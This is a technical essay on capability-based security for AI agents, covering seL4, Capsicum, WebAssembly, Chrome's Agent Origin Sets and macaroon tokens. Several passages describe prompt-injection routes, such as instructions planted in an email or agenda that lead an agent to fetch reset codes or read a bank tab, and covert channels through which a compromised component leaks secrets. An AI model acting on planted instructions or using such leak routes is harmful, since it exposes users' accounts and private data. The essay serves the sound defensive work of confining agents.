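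The agent can now observe the user's request and the messages in the thread that Priya sent or received. It cannot reach the other folders, the files or the bank tab. The notification with the verification code still appears on the monitor, but the agent cannot see it, because it has no reference to the display and so cannot take a screenshot. It also has no reference to the camera. If Priya's email contains a planted instruction to look up a password reset code, the agent has no reference it could use to find one.

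The agent can still see things in the thread that it doesn't need for the reply. For example, Priya may have explained last week that she was seeing a doctor on Wednesday. Restricting the agent's view to her latest message would hide this, but then the agent wouldn't understand "same place as before?" Object capabilities enforce whichever boundary the programmer draws, but they don't help the programmer decide whether to draw it around the message or the thread.

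If the user types the whole request into a chat window instead, the user hasn't designated a thread yet. The agent can send the words "email from Priya" to a powerbox, which searches the mailbox itself and shows the user any matches. The user picks one, and the agent never sees the other results. This takes one extra click, and it works less well for requests like "answer anything urgent", where a program has to read the messages to find out which ones to pick.

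### The claim that capabilities cannot be confined

Confinement means that a component can obtain authority and pass on information only through approved channels. Critics have long argued that capability systems cannot provide it. In a widely cited paper on Java security, Dan Wallach and colleagues found these systems fundamentally flawed because any two programs that can exchange references can share their access without the system's approval.

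In their 2003 paper, Miller and colleagues reply that one program can pass a capability to another only if it already has a reference to that other program. Whoever sets up the system can withhold that reference. They suspect the critics have physical keys in mind, which anyone can copy and give to anyone else. They agree that if capabilities worked like that, neither confinement nor revocation would be possible.

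Much of the criticism goes back to an attack that Boebert described in 1984. The attack is on a system with a high and a low level of secrecy. Programs at the high level may read low memory but must not write to it, since that could disclose secrets.

1. A low-level program has a capability to write to low memory. It stores a copy of this capability in low memory.
2. A high-level program reads low memory, as the rules allow, and so obtains the capability.
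3. The high-level program reads a secret and uses the capability to write it into low memory.

The attack works only if reading data and reading capabilities are the same operation. Miller and colleagues point out that nearly all capability systems separate them. If the high-level program may read only data from low memory, it gets no capability in step 2. They also cite a formal proof that a system can enforce both confinement and the secrecy rules if it controls the two kinds of transfer independently.

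They concede that the attack succeeds where a capability is just a string of bits, unless the designers take extra precautions. This exception matters for agents because a model that held one of Waterken's access-granting web addresses could copy it into an email. That is another reason to show the model only labels.

Confinement also has to work for software from a supplier the user does not trust. Miller and Shapiro compare this to buying a pocket calculator. The buyer can see that no wires come out of the box, so they can enter financial figures without worrying that the maker will learn them (the comparison assumes a time before wireless). In a capability system, the supplier delivers only code. The customer creates the running program from it and supplies every reference the program starts with. The supplier packages the code in a factory, a trusted kind of object that holds code and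 no capabilities, so the customer can check that nothing else was delivered. The customer can make as many calculators from the factory as needed, and the calculators cannot communicate with one another unless the customer connects them.

Miller and Shapiro contrast this with a calculator that its maker already runs on a website. The customer cannot tell what else that program is connected to, and Miller and Shapiro do not claim to confine the information it receives. An agent usually combines both cases. The program that runs the agent's loop can start on the user's machine with only the references the user supplies, but if the model runs on its maker's servers, one of those references has to be a connection to those servers. The rules can ensure that the connection leads only to that provider, but they cannot restrict what the provider does with the text, so the thread view has to limit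 what gets sent.

### Revocation and what the agent already knows

Another long-standing criticism is that capabilities cannot be revoked. Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote in 2001 that delegation in such systems is trivial and "revocation is infeasible". Miller and colleagues agree that this is literally true, since nobody can take a reference away from a program that has it. But if the reference points to a forwarder, which passes requests on to the real object, the forwarder can be switched off and the reference stops working. Karger had worried that long chains of forwarders would slow a system down, but he also suggested storing the result of each chain for reuse. Two capability operating systems, KeyKOS and EROS, did this.

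Part of the dispute is about what counts as access. Miller and Shapiro distinguish authority from permission, which covers only the references a program holds directly. An agent with a forwarder never had permission to use the mailbox itself, only authority over it, and using the switch ends that authority. The distinction also affects investigations. In 1984, Karger and Herbert proposed giving security officers a list of everyone with permission to access a compromised object. For Priya's thread, that list would include the thread view but not the agent that read her email through it. To find the agent, an investigator would need the forwarder to keep a record of its use.

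None of this erases what the agent has already read. Miller's membrane code returns data unwrapped, with a comment explaining that data gives "only irrevocable knowledge". When the agent calls `read`, it receives the thread as text, and that text stays in its context after the trusted program calls `revoke`. The agent cannot read any message Priya sends after that, but it can still repeat what she said about her doctor, and a copy of her words may remain on the provider's servers.

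A program can also pass on information without passing on the reference it used to get it. Miller and Shapiro give the example of a program that lacks permission to read a password file but learns its contents because another program sends it the text. In the same way, an agent could summarise Priya's thread for a second agent that never had access to the mailbox. The second agent would still have the summary after the first agent's access was revoked.

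Confinement can stop the summary from reaching the second agent only if it is in place before the first agent reads the thread, because cutting a connection later does not bring back what has already passed through it. If the first agent's only outgoing connections lead to Priya and the model provider, her words can go only to them by any route the rules cover.

The same goes for text that gives access to an account elsewhere, such as a password reset link. Once a thread view has shown the agent a reset link, only the service that issued the link can cancel it, and switching off the view does not.

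### Hardened JavaScript and the Endo agent

E never became a mainstream language, but JavaScript, which runs in every web browser, can follow much the same rules. In ordinary JavaScript, programs running together share built-in objects, such as the one that defines how lists behave, and any program can alter these objects for the rest. The open-source project Endo provides a hardened version with three additions. "Lockdown" makes the built-in objects safe to share, "harden" does the same for other objects a program hands out, and a "compartment" gives a program its own global objects and modules.

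Code in a compartment can obtain a capability only as an argument, as the result of a call, or from the globals and modules that the compartment's creator supplied. Miller calls passing arguments and returning results introduction, and supplying globals endowment. Agoric, which runs smart contracts (programs on a blockchain), and the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask use hardened JavaScript in production to contain code that other people wrote.

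Endo demonstrates the approach with a daemon, a background program that hosts guest programs in separate hardened JavaScript processes. According to Endo, the daemon manages each user's access to storage and computing, and passes guests' requests to the user. Users can choose their own names for the capabilities they hold.

An AI agent can be a guest of this kind. *Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, a GitHub proposal by kriskowal, would start the agent with storage for its own named references, a way to exchange messages with the user, and one process in which to run code. The agent could ask for further capabilities and save those it received. Even to connect to a model, it would have to request a network address and a credential for OpenAI's service. If the model wrote code, the agent would request to run it, and the user would see that request. The proposal reports no results, and its sections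 on security considerations and testing are empty, so it is best read as a design.

Showing users every piece of code could bring back the problem with confirmation prompts that Habitat Chronicles describes. A script is harder to judge than a file name, and few people would read the twentieth one carefully. The compartment limits the harm when they don't. If the script for answering Priya runs with only the thread view, a user who approves it without reading it risks a bad reply and whatever the thread contains, but not the bank tab.

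## Enforcement by the operating system: seL4 and its relatives

A hardened JavaScript compartment restricts only JavaScript code. A program in another language, or an attacker who exploits a flaw in the JavaScript engine, has whatever authority the operating system gives the process. On most desktops that is the user's full authority. An operating system built on capabilities can apply capability rules to every program, whatever language it is written in.

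seL4 is the most thoroughly verified system of this kind. It is a microkernel, so only the code that needs full control of the processor runs with that control, and file systems, network code and device drivers run as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the kernel at about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, against tens of millions in a mainstream operating system. That is small enough for researchers to have proved that the code does what its specification says.

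### Slots, rights and revocation

An seL4 program never handles a capability directly. The kernel keeps capabilities in tables called CNodes, which programs cannot read or write as ordinary memory. Each slot in a table is empty or contains one capability. According to the *seL4 Reference Manual* (Grosvenor and Walker, 2026), a program uses a capability by giving the kernel a slot number, which the kernel looks up in the program's own tables. An agent that guesses numbers can therefore use only capabilities it already has. The labels that stand in for references in a language model's context work the same way, but in seL4 the kernel keeps the table.

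Some capabilities also carry rights, which determine what the holder can do:

| Capability to | Read | Write | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| An endpoint, through which programs exchange messages | Receive messages | Send messages | Send capabilities along with a message |
| A notification, which carries simple signals | Wait for a signal | Send a signal | Does not apply |
| A page of memory | Read the page | Change the page | Does not apply |

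A fourth right, GrantReply, lets a sender pass along only a single-use capability to answer its message.

A program can make a new capability from one it holds, with the same rights or fewer. If it requests more, the kernel silently gives the copy only the rights of the source. The program can also attach a badge, a number that the kernel delivers with every message sent through the copy. A mail service could give each agent instance a capability with a different badge, which the instance cannot change, and use the badge to identify which instance made each request.

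To pass a capability to another program, the sender puts its slot number in a message and the receiver sets aside an empty slot. The kernel copies the capability into that slot only if the sender has the Grant right on that endpoint. Without Grant, only the text of the message arrives. This separation between data and capabilities defeats Boebert's attack.

The kernel also records which capabilities derive from which. Revoking a capability deletes everything derived from it, in every program's tables, whereas in E the holder of a revoked forwarder keeps a reference that no longer works. However, for most kinds of object, seL4 treats a copy of a copy as a sibling of the first copy, so a program that passes on a capability it received usually cannot revoke it from the recipient. The holder of the original can, but doing so also deletes the first copy.

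### A camera that only answers one question

When seL4 starts, it gives the first program capabilities to all the memory the kernel does not need. That program has to create the other programs and give them their capabilities, and a mistake at this point could undermine the access limits the kernel enforces afterwards. Developers can describe the intended distribution in a language called capDL, and an initialiser reads the description when the machine starts and sets up the system to match. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports a proof that the initialiser does this correctly on some configurations.

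Suppose a user wants an agent to hold back reminders when nobody is at the desk. The agent needs to know whether a person is there, but it has no need to see the room. A configuration with three components could look like this, in a simplified notation instead of capDL's own:

```
driver     camera_registers   read, write
           frames             read, write
           frame_ready        signal

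detector   frames             read
           frame_ready        wait
           answer             signal, badge 1   (person present)
           answer             signal, badge 2   (nobody present)

agent      answer             wait
```

Here `frames` is a region of memory, and `frame_ready` and `answer` are notifications. The listing leaves out each component's private memory and the agent's connection to its model. The driver operates the camera through its registers, copies each picture into `frames` and signals the detector. The detector examines the picture and signals through one of its two capabilities to `answer`.

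A notification stores a single number, and each signal switches on the bits of the signal's badge in that number. When the agent checks `answer`, it gets 1 if somebody is present, 2 if nobody is, 3 if the detector has sent both signals since the last check, and 0 if the detector has sent neither.

The agent cannot read `frames` directly, because a program can read only the pages in its own address space, and adding a page there requires a capability to that page. It cannot take the detector's capability to `frames` without a capability to the table that holds it. The agent also cannot ask the detector for the capability, because the right to wait on `answer` does not let it send anything. Notifications cannot carry capabilities, so even a detector under an attacker's control could not give its capability to the agent.

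Such a detector could still leak information through its answers. Each check gives the agent one of four numbers, which is two bits. At ten checks a second, the detector could send 20 bits a second. An uncompressed greyscale picture of 640 by 480 pixels would take about 34 hours to send, though a small or compressed one would take far less. If the camera can see a six-digit verification code on a phone, the detector could pass it on in one second. The detector therefore has to be part of the trusted base, because the narrow channel is a good defence against leaking video but does little to protect short secrets.

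Now suppose a developer wants the agent to explain false alarms and adds one line:

```
agent      answer             wait
           frames             read
```

The agent can now read every picture and send it to the model's provider. The initialiser sets up this configuration as accurately as the first, and every proof about the kernel still holds.

A mistake with the Grant right is harder to spot. Suppose the developer makes `answer` an endpoint so that the detector can report how many people are present, and gives the detector Grant on it. The agent's lines in the configuration still do not mention `frames`, but the detector can now send the agent a capability to read them. If the agent can manage its own memory, it can then add the pages to its address space. Somebody checking the configuration therefore has to follow every path that capabilities could take. Even without Grant, a compromised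 detector could send the picture itself in pieces, because messages through an endpoint contain data.

### The integrity proof

In 2011 Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, proved two properties of the kernel. They describe a system by a policy *P*, a set of triples such as (detector, Read, frames). Let auth(*s*) be the authority that components actually have when the system is in state *s*, and let *s* → *s′* be one call to the kernel by component *c*. In simplified form, the theorems are:

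```
Authority confinement:  if auth(s) ⊆ P, then auth(s′) ⊆ P

Integrity:              if auth(s) ⊆ P, then everything that differs
                        between s and s′ is something P lets c change
```

The first property holds after every call, so if the policy gives the agent no authority to read `frames`, no sequence of calls by these three components can give it that authority, whatever code they run. Miller makes a similar argument about separate groups of objects, but Sewell and colleagues proved their result for the C code of a working kernel, and a computer checked the proof.

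The policy must not give whichever component is running complete control over another. If one component can send capabilities to another through Grant, the policy has to treat the two as having complete control over each other, and in practice as a single component. This rules out the version of the camera system with the Grant right, where the agent and the detector would count as one component that may read `frames`.

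Some systems need a component with more authority than these conditions allow. Sewell and colleagues describe a terminal that switches between two networks with different levels of secrecy. Its router is a complete copy of Linux, too large to verify. At each switch, a small manager destroys the router, starts a fresh one and connects it to the chosen network. The theorems cover the router but not the manager, which somebody has to verify separately. A program that started a new agent instance with different capabilities for each task would also fall outside the theorems and need separate verification.

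The integrity theorem limits what a component can change, and authority confinement limits which components can hold a capability to read something. Neither stops the kernel itself from leaking information, for example through an error code that depends on another program's data.

### The information-flow proof

In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues closed much of this gap in *seL4* with a proof covering the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. They divide the system into partitions and use the access policy to derive which partitions may influence which others. In the camera system, information may flow from the driver to the detector and from the detector to the agent, but not directly from the driver to the agent or in the opposite direction.

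The theorem compares two possible states of the system, *s* and *t*. Let sources(*n*, *s*, *p*) be the set containing partition *p* and every partition that the policy allows to influence *p*, directly or through other partitions, over the next *n* steps.

```
if s and t agree on the scheduler and on sources(n, s, p),
then after n steps the two resulting states agree on p
```

Suppose another partition contains the user's bank records and has no path to the agent. Changing those records then changes nothing in the agent's partition. The guarantee for the pictures is weaker, because the policy allows information about them to reach the agent through the detector. The theorem shows that the kernel opens no other route, but how much information passes through the detector depends on the two badges and the detector's code.

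Murray and colleagues set several conditions on the configuration:

- The access policy must be well formed and must match the system's starting state.
- Partitions take turns on a fixed schedule, and each of them may know the schedule.
- Only the timer may interrupt the processor, so the camera driver has to keep checking whether a new picture is ready.
- Partitions connected by an ordinary message endpoint count as able to influence each other in both directions. One-way communication has to use notifications or shared memory.
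- Channels between partitions must last as long as the system runs.

The last condition came out of the proof work. The kernel destroys an object when somebody deletes the last capability to it, and Murray and colleagues found that another partition could detect the destruction. They solve this by keeping a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary in a table no partition can reach.

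This suits a device with one fixed job better than an assistant that needs new access for every task. If a trusted mail program sent the agent a capability to Priya's thread in the morning and destroyed the channel in the afternoon, the proof would no longer apply. The program could instead keep a permanent channel to the agent and put only the current thread's text into it. But then the mail program controls what the agent sees, and the kernel only ensures that the agent cannot bypass it.

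The integrity and information-flow proofs also depend on the earlier proof that the C code matches its specification. That proof assumes that the hardware, the assembly code and the kernel's boot code are correct. The hardware model leaves out direct memory access, in which a device reads or writes memory without going through the processor. Cameras commonly deliver pictures this way, so a compromised driver could use `camera_registers` to make the camera write its pictures into the agent's memory without any capability check.

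Many machines have an IOMMU, which restricts the memory a device can reach. Heiser describes using one to confine Linux drivers in LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. This is a sensible defence, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of them takes the IOMMU into account. With a typical camera, the trusted base would have to include the driver and the IOMMU setup as well as the detector.

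### Leaks through timing

The proofs also do not cover information that leaks through timing. Processors keep recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. If the detector uses more of a shared cache when the picture contains a face, the agent's later memory accesses may take longer, and the agent can time them. A model on a remote server could not measure this delay itself, but code it writes and runs on the detector's machine could.

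*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes time protection, the attempt to close such channels. Qian Ge and colleagues found that, for every piece of hardware whose state affects speed, the system must either divide the hardware between programs or clear that state before switching from one program to the next. If it clears the state, it must also wait until the longest possible switch time has passed, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing.

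The operating system can divide the larger caches, though this often uses more memory. It cannot divide the small ones inside each processor core, and Ge found that the x86 and Arm processors tested had no instruction to clear some of their internal state. That left channels no operating system could close. Sison's group has since worked with ETH Zürich on a processor called Cheshire, which has an instruction that clears all such state in a core and waits for a set time. The operating system can also divide Cheshire's shared cache flexibly and clear it one part at a time.

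The proof that seL4 enforces time protection on such hardware is still under way. Sison reports in *Verification and cross-domain communication update* that a new approach has removed the main reason the work kept breaking seL4's existing proofs. The group is also developing one-way communication between partitions that does not leak timing information back to the sender. The link from the detector to the agent would need this property.

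### Where the proofs stand

The main proofs now cover these processor families, in specific configurations:

| Processor | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | C code, integrity, confidentiality, compiled code, starting configuration |
| 64-bit Arm | C code, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V | C code, integrity, confidentiality, compiled code |
| 64-bit x86 | C code |

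The entries for compiled code draw on Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. The proof of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm dates from 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced it some time after a proof of the C code for seL4's newer real-time version on RISC-V. Heiser notes that the verification covers only one processor core so far. On an ordinary Intel or AMD desktop, seL4 would therefore have no security proofs, and even the proof of its C code would apply only if it ran on a single core.

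According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since researchers completed the first proof in 2009. The Foundation has an interest in this claim, but the claim is specific, and the Foundation also publishes errors found elsewhere in the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists two that affected verified configurations. In one, a program with certain capabilities could crash a 32-bit Arm system through a cache operation that the proofs assume works. Systems built with Microkit, a toolkit for seL4 systems with a fixed structure, do not give their components those capabilities, so least authority limited the damage from this kernel flaw.

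The other flaw was that the kernel mishandled a register, a small storage location in the processor, when switching between certain programs. Murray and colleagues had warned about almost exactly this in 2013. They pointed out that if the kernel failed to clear a register missing from their model, information could leak even though the proof might still hold.

The same release fixed a more serious flaw in an unverified x86 configuration, where a virtual machine and the program managing it could together run their own code with full kernel privileges. For version 17.0.0, the developers audited the parts of the kernel outside the proofs, and the seL4 Foundation credits Anthropic with reporting a number of the issues. All these findings support the view that the proved code is unusually reliable, but they also show that a system can still fail if an assumption behind the proofs is false.

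The proofs also don't yet cover everything a programmer would like to rely on. They show that the code matches a formal specification, but Sison points out that nobody has yet fully proved that this specification matches the manual's English descriptions of what each system call does for a program. His group reports that proofs for some calls are almost complete.

A bigger practical problem for a desktop agent is that seL4 controls access to pages of memory and channels between programs, not to individual emails or browser tabs. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes" because it comes without even a file system. A user who wants a familiar mail program and browser would probably run Linux in a virtual machine on top of it. seL4 could deny that whole virtual machine access to the camera, but an agent running inside it with the user's account would again have ambient authority over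 the mailbox and the bank tab.

### Read-only access in KeyKOS and EROS

A read-only capability can still let an agent change data if the object it refers to contains other capabilities. Suppose a photo album object holds a capability to each of its folders. An agent with read-only access to the album cannot replace a folder, but it can take out a folder's capability and, if that capability allows writing, use it to delete the folder's pictures.

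KeyKOS solved this with sense keys. When a program fetches a capability through a sense key, the kernel weakens it first. A capability to a page becomes read-only, and a capability to a container becomes another sense key. If the kernel cannot weaken a capability, the program gets a useless value instead. EROS, a later system modelled on KeyKOS, generalised the idea with a "weak" right that any capability to a container could carry. In both systems, read-only access extends to everything the holder can reach through the sense key or weak capability. This works like Miller's membrane with a fixed rule against writing, which the kernel enforces.

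This was particularly useful for confinement, because a program cannot use a transitive read-only capability to write a message for somebody else to read. When EROS checked whether a new program would start out confined, it could accept such capabilities without further inspection and examine only those that might let information out. Shapiro and Weber published a proof of this mechanism in 2000.

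The reasoning holds only if the program has no other way to send information out. An agent has one, because it has to write a reply and usually sends its whole context to a model on somebody else's server. A weak capability to the user's home folder would protect every file from changes but let the agent read everything in the folder and its subfolders, including files the user adds later. Read access for an agent that can communicate therefore needs to be granted as carefully as write access. The thread view is safer than a weak capability to the mailbox, even though the thread view lets the agent send something.

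### Capsicum and WebAssembly on ordinary systems

Few people will replace their operating system to run an agent, but existing systems can provide some of the same protection. Capsicum, which Robert Watson and colleagues presented in 2010, adds capabilities to Unix. FreeBSD has included it by default since 2014, but the main Linux kernel has not adopted it.

Capsicum builds on file descriptors, the numbers that Unix programs use to refer to open files. A program first opens what it needs and then calls `cap_enter`. From then on, neither it nor any process it starts can open a file by its full path or connect to a new network address. It can still use the descriptors it has and open files inside a directory for which it has a descriptor. Another call removes individual rights from a descriptor, such as the right to write. Under Capsicum, `cat` could run with access to only the two files that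 the shell opened for it.

The camera system would translate fairly directly. A small starting program opens the camera and a pipe, gives the detector the camera and the write end of the pipe, and gives the agent the read end. The system should use a pipe rather than a Unix socket because programs can pass descriptors to each other through a socket. This is the same choice as leaving out Grant in seL4. But a pipe carries arbitrary data, so a compromised detector could quickly send a whole picture through it.

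Capsicum also has no counterpart to seL4's record of derived capabilities, so a program generally cannot take back a descriptor after sending it to another process. The entire FreeBSD kernel is in the trusted base. Many programs open files by name while they run, so developers have to adapt them to work in capability mode.

WebAssembly is a compact format for programs that run inside browsers and other host software. A WebAssembly program can compute with its own memory, but for anything else it has to call functions that the host supplies. The WebAssembly System Interface, or WASI, standardises such functions for files, clocks, network connections and so on. If the host gives the program one folder, the program can open files in that folder but cannot refer to the rest of the disk.

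Since version 0.2, released in 2024, WASI programs have referred to open files and similar resources by handles. The host looks up each handle in a table it keeps for that component, much as seL4 looks up a slot. A host can also define new functions, so it could supply a program with `person_present` and nothing else connected to the camera. The protection depends on the security of the host software and the operating system beneath it, and on how narrowly the host grants access. A host that supplies the user's entire home folder keeps very little from the program.

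### AI agents on these systems

In August 2025 Microsoft released Wassette, open-source software that runs an agent's tools as WebAssembly components and lets each one use only the files and network addresses that its policy permits. Wassette restricts the tools, but the agent that calls them runs outside it and still sees whatever they return.

seL4 has a longer record in other fields. Heiser lists autonomous aircraft, national security systems, electric cars from the manufacturer NIO and the seL4 Foundation's own website, but no AI agents.

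*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system designed for agents and names seL4, KeyKOS, EROS and Capsicum among its forerunners. Before an agent starts, the system receives a manifest that lists the documents the agent may read, the places it may write to, the network addresses it may contact and the actions that need a person's approval. The system then builds an environment that contains only the functions the manifest allows, so an agent whose manifest does not mention the network has no network functions to call. A gateway holds passwords and session cookies so that the agent can use a service without seeing them.

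The proposal also addresses a weakness of sandboxes, which can allow a series of legitimate steps that together leak confidential information. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to read an internal service, summarise the contents with a model and write a report. Their system would label data by source and check the labels before anything leaves. Since nobody can yet trace a model's output back to particular inputs, a strict system would have to give everything the model writes the labels of all its inputs.

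AgenticOS is a design, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether to build the agent's environment with WebAssembly or another technology. They also assume that manifests come from a trusted source. Someone or something would still have to write a manifest for a request such as "reply to Priya's email".

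## Logged-in sessions and account credentials

An operating system can block an agent's access to a camera or a folder, but it usually treats a browser as a single program. The user may be logged in to a bank, a shop and a mail provider in that browser at the same time, and an agent that controls the browser can read all of these accounts without knowing any password.

A session is the period in which a site accepts a login cookie, and it often lasts for weeks. It is ambient authority because the browser attaches the cookie automatically, so an agent can enter the user's account on a site just by naming the site.

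The same-origin policy normally stops one site's page from reading another's, but a browser agent bypasses it. An origin is the combination of a protocol, a host name and a port, so a mail site and a bank's site are different origins. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, text planted on one page could make the agent read data from another site.

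Companies now offer agents access to live sessions as a feature. Google launched auto browse, an agent that opens sites and clicks for the user, in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). In December it extended the feature to a cheaper subscription in the US and India (McNeal, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT can also work in a user's open Chrome tabs. Its Work mode can act in them, while its Chat mode only reads them (Rijo, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, 2026). Chat mode puts the money in a bank account at less risk, but it can still disclose the balance.

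### From one click to several accounts

Suppose Priya's email asks whether Thursday works and links to a draft agenda. The agent handles the email in the user's everyday browser.

1. The agent opens the mail site. The browser sends the cookie, and the page shows the inbox, with the sender and opening words of each recent message.
2. The agent opens Priya's message and clicks the link to the agenda. The agenda is on a document service from the same mail provider, so the mail login covers it and the page opens in the user's account.
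3. A button on that page leads to all the user's documents. The same login may also open the calendar, the address book and the photos.
4. Some unrelated sites let people sign in with their mail account. If the user has done this before, the agent can often enter those sites with a click or two.
5. On many other sites, the agent can request a password reset and read the link when it arrives in the inbox.

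The first two steps are sensible, since the agenda might affect the answer. A well-behaved agent would stop there, but nothing in the browser makes it stop, and an instruction planted in the agenda could make it continue. The agent can switch to the bank tab directly, without following a chain of links.

The available remedies range from coarse to fine:

| What the agent has | What it can read |
|---|---|
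| The user's everyday browser profile | Every signed-in account |
| A separate profile, signed in only to mail | The mailbox and anything else the mail login opens |
| The same profile, limited to the mail site | The mailbox |
| A token for reading mail | The mailbox |
| A token for Priya's thread | The thread |
| Access to a broker that holds the mail token | Whatever the broker is willing to fetch |

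### A separate browser profile

A browser profile has its own cookies, history and saved passwords, so an agent using a new profile starts logged out of every site. It can still compare flight prices or read public documentation, and there is little reason to give it any logins for such tasks.

To reply to Priya, though, the agent needs access to mail, and once the user signs in to mail in the new profile, most of the list above applies again. The agent still can't get into the bank account unless the bank accepts the mail login or a password reset by email. The user could instead give the agent its own mail account and forward Priya's message to it. The agent would then see only that email, but Priya would get her answer from an unfamiliar address.

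Separate profiles also keep data apart only inside the browser. An agent that can take screenshots of the desktop or run commands under the user's account may still be able to see what is in the everyday profile.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google's design for Chrome tries to limit which sites the agent can read or act on without making the user set up a profile for each task. Parker (2025) describes the mechanism, called Agent Origin Sets, in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. For each task, Chrome keeps a read-only set of origins whose content the agent may receive and a read-writable set where it may also click and type.

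Suppose the user asks the agent to check the calendar and tell Priya whether Thursday works. The full design would handle the request like this:

1. The planner, the Gemini model that reads pages and chooses actions, proposes the origins it wants to use. Here they are the calendar and the mail site.
2. A gating function decides which of them are relevant. It receives no web content, so a malicious page cannot address it directly. It puts the calendar in the read-only set and the mail site in the read-writable set.
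3. Chrome sends the model content from those two origins only. Many pages contain frames, which are smaller pages embedded from elsewhere, such as advertisements. If a frame comes from an origin outside the sets, Chrome withholds it from the model, although the user still sees it.
4. The agent looks up Thursday and writes the reply. It cannot change an appointment, because the calendar is read-only.
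5. If the planner wants to visit another origin, a second model checks whether the visit fits the task before Chrome adds the origin and loads the page. The same check applies when a page redirects the browser by itself.
6. If the model composes an address itself, a fixed rule allows only known, public addresses. Without this rule, the model could leak a bank balance just by requesting an address with the number in it.

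The user can also share an open page with the agent, but text on that page cannot add an origin without the gating function's approval. Parker says Chrome similarly divides the agent's other tools into those that read and those that write.

This attenuates a whole browser session, and Chrome enforces the limits outside the model. If the bank's origin is in neither set, Chrome never sends the balance to the planner, so no wording on a web page can make the planner print it. Withholding frames is particularly useful because it reduces what the agent sees on pages it has good reason to open and removes a common place for attackers to plant instructions.

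The sets are coarse, however. A mailbox is usually one origin, so an agent allowed to read Priya's message can read every message. The design also lets the agent copy data from any readable origin to any writable one. In the example, the agent could email the user's whole calendar to Priya if she asked for it.

A more serious doubt is whether an attacker could influence which origins are added to the sets. Chrome enforces the boundary with ordinary code, but a model judges whether a new origin is relevant. That model, a variant of what Google calls the User Alignment Critic, sees only a description of the proposed action, which Parker says prevents a web page from poisoning it directly. But the planner that proposes the action has read the page. If an attacker has influenced the planner, it might propose visiting the bank to check that the user can afford Thursday's lunch. The critic may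 well reject this, but Parker gives no figures on how often it catches such attempts.

Chrome has some fixed rules that do not depend on a model's judgement. It checks each site against a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical sites, and asks the user before the agent visits one on the list. The agent is also supposed to pause before it sends a message or completes a purchase, though Parker says only that it "will try to" do so.

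Google's first version was simpler than the design. Parker states that it tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before refining them. Without a separate read-only set, Chrome could not let the agent see the calendar while preventing it from changing an appointment. Parker does not say whether the first version withheld content from every origin outside the set it tracked, which is the most important question about that version for someone concerned about incidental observation.

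### What Google has shipped and proposed since

According to *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026), Chrome limits an agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task" and prevents a compromised agent from acting on unrelated sites where the user is logged in. The description does not distinguish between reading and writing, so it does not show whether Chrome now enforces the read-only set.

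Berschadski also explains that, in the business version of Chrome, an agent cannot access data that the employee is not authorised to see. This would stop the agent that looked up everyone's salary for a colleague. However, if an employee who is allowed to see the salaries asks the agent to book a meeting room, the agent can still access them. The business version can also inspect what agents transfer and block attempts to send personal or financial data to public language models. Chrome's history labels pages that an agent opened in the background, which helps an employee find out afterwards what it visited.

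The protections apply to a growing range of sessions. In July 2026, Gemini Spark, another Google agent, gained the ability to use the accounts a person has signed in to in Chrome (Sood, 2026, *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*).

In November, Google engineers proposed adding agent permissions to WebDriver BiDi, a protocol that programs use to control browsers. *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁”* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays Neowin's report on the proposal. The browser would control which sites an agent may visit, and whether it may click or type there. A user could let an agent look for products in a shop but keep it off an outside payment site, and could withdraw permission while the agent was working. Google hopes to make this part of the standard so that other browsers can adopt it. It is still a prototype, and Google has not decided whether to put it in Chrome.

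The prototype cannot detect what a button does, so an agent with permission to click on a site could press "Delete". Similarly, a rule that lets the agent read the mail site cannot separate Priya's message from one with a password reset link, because both come from the same origin.

### Tokens that cover less than an account

A program can often avoid the browser and use a service's API, an interface for programs. Instead of a cookie, it presents an access token, a string that the service issues once the user approves. Each token has a scope, which determines what it allows. A token for reading email doesn't give access to the user's documents or to the sites that accept the email login. It still exposes password-reset links, because those arrive by email.

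Services usually offer a few broad scopes, and one for reading mail typically covers the whole mailbox. The user's mail program can get a token for a single thread only if the service offers one.

Macaroons, a token format that researchers from Google and elsewhere published in 2014, let whoever holds a token narrow it without contacting the service. They rely on HMAC, a standard function that turns a key and a piece of text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. A macaroon for Priya's thread could look like this:

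```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "mailbox 31")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "thread = 4182")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time is before 15:00")
```

Only the mail service has `K`. It gives the user's mail program the text "mailbox 31" and the code `s0`, which together open the whole mailbox. The mail program then adds three conditions, called caveats, and computes a new code for each one, using the previous code as the key. It hands over "mailbox 31", the three caveats and `s3`, but not the earlier codes.

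To check a request, the service starts from `K`, recomputes the chain and compares the result with `s3`. It then checks that the request meets every caveat. To remove the time limit, someone would need `s2`, which they don't have and cannot derive from `s3`. But they can add a caveat, since that requires only `s3`. An agent could therefore give a helper a version that expires five minutes earlier, without either of them asking the mail service.

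A caveat can also require proof from a third party. For example, the mail program could allow sending only if the token comes with a fresh confirmation from the user's phone.

The narrowing happens offline, but the service must be able to interpret the caveats. If its software does not recognize threads, it cannot enforce "thread = 4182" and should refuse the request. The mail program must also keep `s0` where the agent cannot read it, or the agent could use that wide token instead of the narrow one.

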